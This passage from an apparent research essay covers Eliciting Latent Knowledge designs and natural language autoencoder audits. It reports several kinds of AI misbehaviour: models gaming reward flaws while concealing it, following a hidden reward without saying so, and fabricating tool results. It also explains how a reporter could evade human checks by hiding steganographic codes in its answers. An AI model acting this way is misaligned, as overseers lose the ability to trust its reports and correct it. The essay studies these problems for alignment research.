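2. The encoder describes a fictional room to the human imitator. A computer in the corner of this room is running C, and what happens next depends on its output.
3. To work out what happens next, the imitator has to work out the output, so it spends most of its steps running C.
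4. The decoder passes the result to the predictor, and the forecast improves.

ARC thought that if the predictor could choose any calculation, and the human model spent nearly all its time on it, this would be an essentially optimal way to use the model. The model's beliefs would then have almost nothing to do with the vault. The imitator would be reasoning correctly about a room that doesn't exist, whereas Hubinger's imaginary cameras at least show it accurate footage.

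How much the trick gains depends on how good the imitator is at inference. Most people are very slow at running a program in their heads, so if the imitator copies an ordinary labeller, honestly describing a falling thief may well be a better use of its time. The counterexample is stronger against a model with superhuman inference, which is a problem for Turner's suggestion of giving the imitator perfect inference.

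ARC's account also leaves out the training questions, which the system has to answer correctly. An encoder that describes a fictional room would lead to wrong answers. An encoder could instead describe the vault as a human viewer would understand it, then add the computer. The training answers would be right, and the imitator would still do useful work, unlike with the naive human simulator. When the screen goes up without a trace, this encoder would describe the diamond as safe. Turner's randomised schedule would not expose the encoder, because it can give the same kind of description at every hand-off.

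### Hiding messages in the answers

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize with a related design, in ARC's category for training a reporter that is useful to another AI. In *ELK contest submission*, the predictor learns about the world only by questioning the reporter. It learns what to ask through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that helps it predict the video. The reporter also trains on human answers, to keep the exchange in ordinary language.

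Turner's predictor can work without using the human imitator, so it doesn't need an honest translation. Krakovna and colleagues' predictor has to rely on the reporter, which puts stronger pressure on the reporter to be informative. The drawback is that everything the predictor uses has to fit into the reporter's answers, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the system less competitive. They hoped that a high-level summary, including facts like whether the diamond is in the room, would be enough for good predictions.

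They also saw two ways for the reporter to be informative without being honest. It could simulate a human while the predictor asks it basic questions such as "what was the input" and then does the forecasting itself, or it could hide information in innocent-looking answers (steganography).

The simplest form of steganography that the Alignment Research Center described hides information in the choice of wording. "The diamond is safe" and "It's safe, the diamond" mean the same to a human, but the reporter and the predictor could use the choice between them to encode extra information. Another form uses questions that humans can't settle. The reporter has the information to answer them, but no label will contradict a false answer, so it can give whichever answers carry the most information.

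A small calculation, which is not ARC's, shows why this can beat honesty. Suppose the true answer to each of ten such questions is "no" nine times out of ten, independently of the others. An honest answer is usually the expected one, so on average it carries only

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of information. In a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often, each answer carries a full bit. Ten coded answers therefore carry 10 bits, while ten honest ones carry about 4.7. If the predictor has more use for those extra bits than for the truth about the ten questions, training favours the code.

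Krakovna replied that a penalty on entropy, the quantity just calculated, would discourage such codes. That works in this example because the honest answers have less entropy than the coded ones, but it wouldn't help if the true answers were "yes" half the time, since the honest answers would then have just as much. Other entrants proposed removing differences in wording, or requiring the answers to be consistent with each other so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

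ARC's harder counterexample gets around these fixes. The reporter picks a complete possible world that fits everything a human could observe, and answers every question as if that world were real. Its answers are consistent and sound natural, but its choice of world encodes a message. For example, the reporter could freely vary what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which is independent of almost everything in the vault. Avoiding questions about the moon wouldn't solve the problem, because when tampering is possible, the camera also leaves many things about the vault unsettled, including whether tampering has occurred. So the reporter might answer "no" to a question about tampering only because "no" is the right symbol in its code.

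ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation, and considered it a substantial extra assumption. It therefore gave prizes to proposals that failed only against this version, and honorable mentions to those that failed against the simple version. Krakovna agreed that an entropy penalty doesn't solve the general problem.

Turner's design leaves less room for this kind of code, because the human imitator thinks about whatever the encoder writes, and a message hidden in the imitator's beliefs has to remain intact through that thinking. The computer in the corner avoids this obstacle by using the thinking itself to carry out the predictor's computation.

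### What the organisers concluded about ELK

Mark Xu wrote in a comment on the results that, after about nine months of work, he and his colleagues had mostly ruled out solving ELK with a "simple trick". They had not found any core obstruction either, and he still put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. This is compatible with Turner's 90% estimate that every simple design has counterexamples, since a solution could be complicated.

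The Alignment Research Center later described the mathematical problem of formalising the presumption of independence as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption means treating quantities as unrelated until one finds a reason to think otherwise. Formalising it is a problem about reasoning with incomplete information, which is very different from finding a better arrangement of predictor, reporter and human model.

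Friedl and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no solution exists, even if the feedback during training is perfect. Better labelling would therefore not get around this result, and ARC had mostly assumed perfect labels too. Like any such result, it depends on how its proof formalises training and honesty.

### Training a translation to be useful

By 2026, researchers had built systems that learn to translate a model's internal state into English because the translation is useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses when it audits new models. Hubinger is a co-author.

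A language model represents its current state as activations, long lists of numbers that people can't read. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a few short passages of English. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

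The researchers built this as a tool for auditing and not to test Turner's idea, so the comparison below is not theirs.

| | Turner's design | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the system translates | The predictor's state | A language model's activation |
| What it translates into | The state of a human mind | A few passages of English |
| What makes a translation useful | It helps predict the video | It helps recover the activation |
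| Training on correct descriptions | Human answers about the vault, throughout | AI-written summaries, at the start only |

The main difference is that no human mind reasons about the English text. The text only has to carry information from one model to another, which makes it closer to the reporter's answers in Krakovna's design. But the assumption being tested is still Turner's, that a system under pressure to produce a useful translation will produce a true one.

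Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. They pointed out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation means.

The text was mostly readable because the researchers first taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a document. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style. The pressure to be useful did not ensure readable text. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. This suggests that Turner's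 encoder would also need a good starting point. Turner had left open whether training could produce a faithful encoder before the other parts.

The researchers also tested for steganography, in which the verbalizer hides a code in its wording. A rewrite that kept the meaning should have destroyed such a code. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points and translated it into French, and each change reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. The reduction didn't grow during training. So the reconstruction depended little on this simple kind of steganography, although the researchers thought it would probably appear with enough optimisation. The test can't detect ARC's harder kind, in which the message lies in what the answers claim, because paraphrasing and translation keep the claims.

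### Useful, but is it true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the descriptions' claims about the document that the language model was reading, which are easy to verify. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that does not appear in it.

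They then deleted claims one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which gives some support to Turner's hope. But deleting false claims related to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Even the wrong chronicle's name apparently helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text concerns Korean history. Both patterns were noisy, and they concern claims about the document, not about what the model was thinking.

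Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the criterion itself is the problem. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. They prefer to test an explanation by intervening in the model, which can expose a wrong explanation. In earlier work they cite, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. Replacing it with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

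In one of their interventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's text did. The researchers edited that text to make even numbers penalised, turned the original and edited texts into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the text had captured a hidden belief. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because the added activation carries the content of the edit and the model may be responding to it as it would to a new instruction. The state clearly affects the choice, but that doesn't settle whether it should be called a belief.

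The strongest evidence for the method comes from an audit in which the researchers already knew the hidden fact. Other researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors using a natural language autoencoder could find this motive without seeing the model's training data, and the autoencoder's own training text contained nothing about the flaws. However, the result depended on which layer's activations the researchers read. At a later layer, the autoencoder's text often named individual flaws but not the motive that connected them.

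### More training and direct supervision

If usefulness reliably led to truth, more training for usefulness should make the autoencoder's text more informative about what the model knows. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They looked for facts that the model picks up from a document but can't report well, such as the writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoder's text than from the document itself. So the text brought out latent knowledge, at least in a model of this size. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the documents alone.

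Another of their tests more closely resembles the vault scenario. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without disclosing it. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions revealed the fabrication with phrases like "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time. The test's scores varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the method.

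Every score rose sharply over the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, some kept rising, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem without writing out the steps. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more. This is a mild, measured case of a problem that ARC and Turner's commenters had described in theory, in which the message most useful to the system is not the one the human needs.

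One variant of the method shows how a description can be useful without explaining anything. It received activations from 12 neighbouring positions in a document, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the document's last 12 tokens, without a description, scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. Copying can therefore account for much of the score, though the variant's scores on the other tests weren't much worse.

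Bazzani and Mossing tried the obvious remedy of rewarding truth directly, by having another AI score the verbalizer's claims against the document and its likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For instance, it described a passage about an event for students of Korean as an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better, making the checkable claims substantially more accurate and the text only slightly vaguer.

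But the judge could reward only what it could check, and it was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the model's inner state. This reward therefore did not directly train the verbalizer to be truthful about that state. Human labels in Turner's design have the same limit, because they cover only situations that people already understand.
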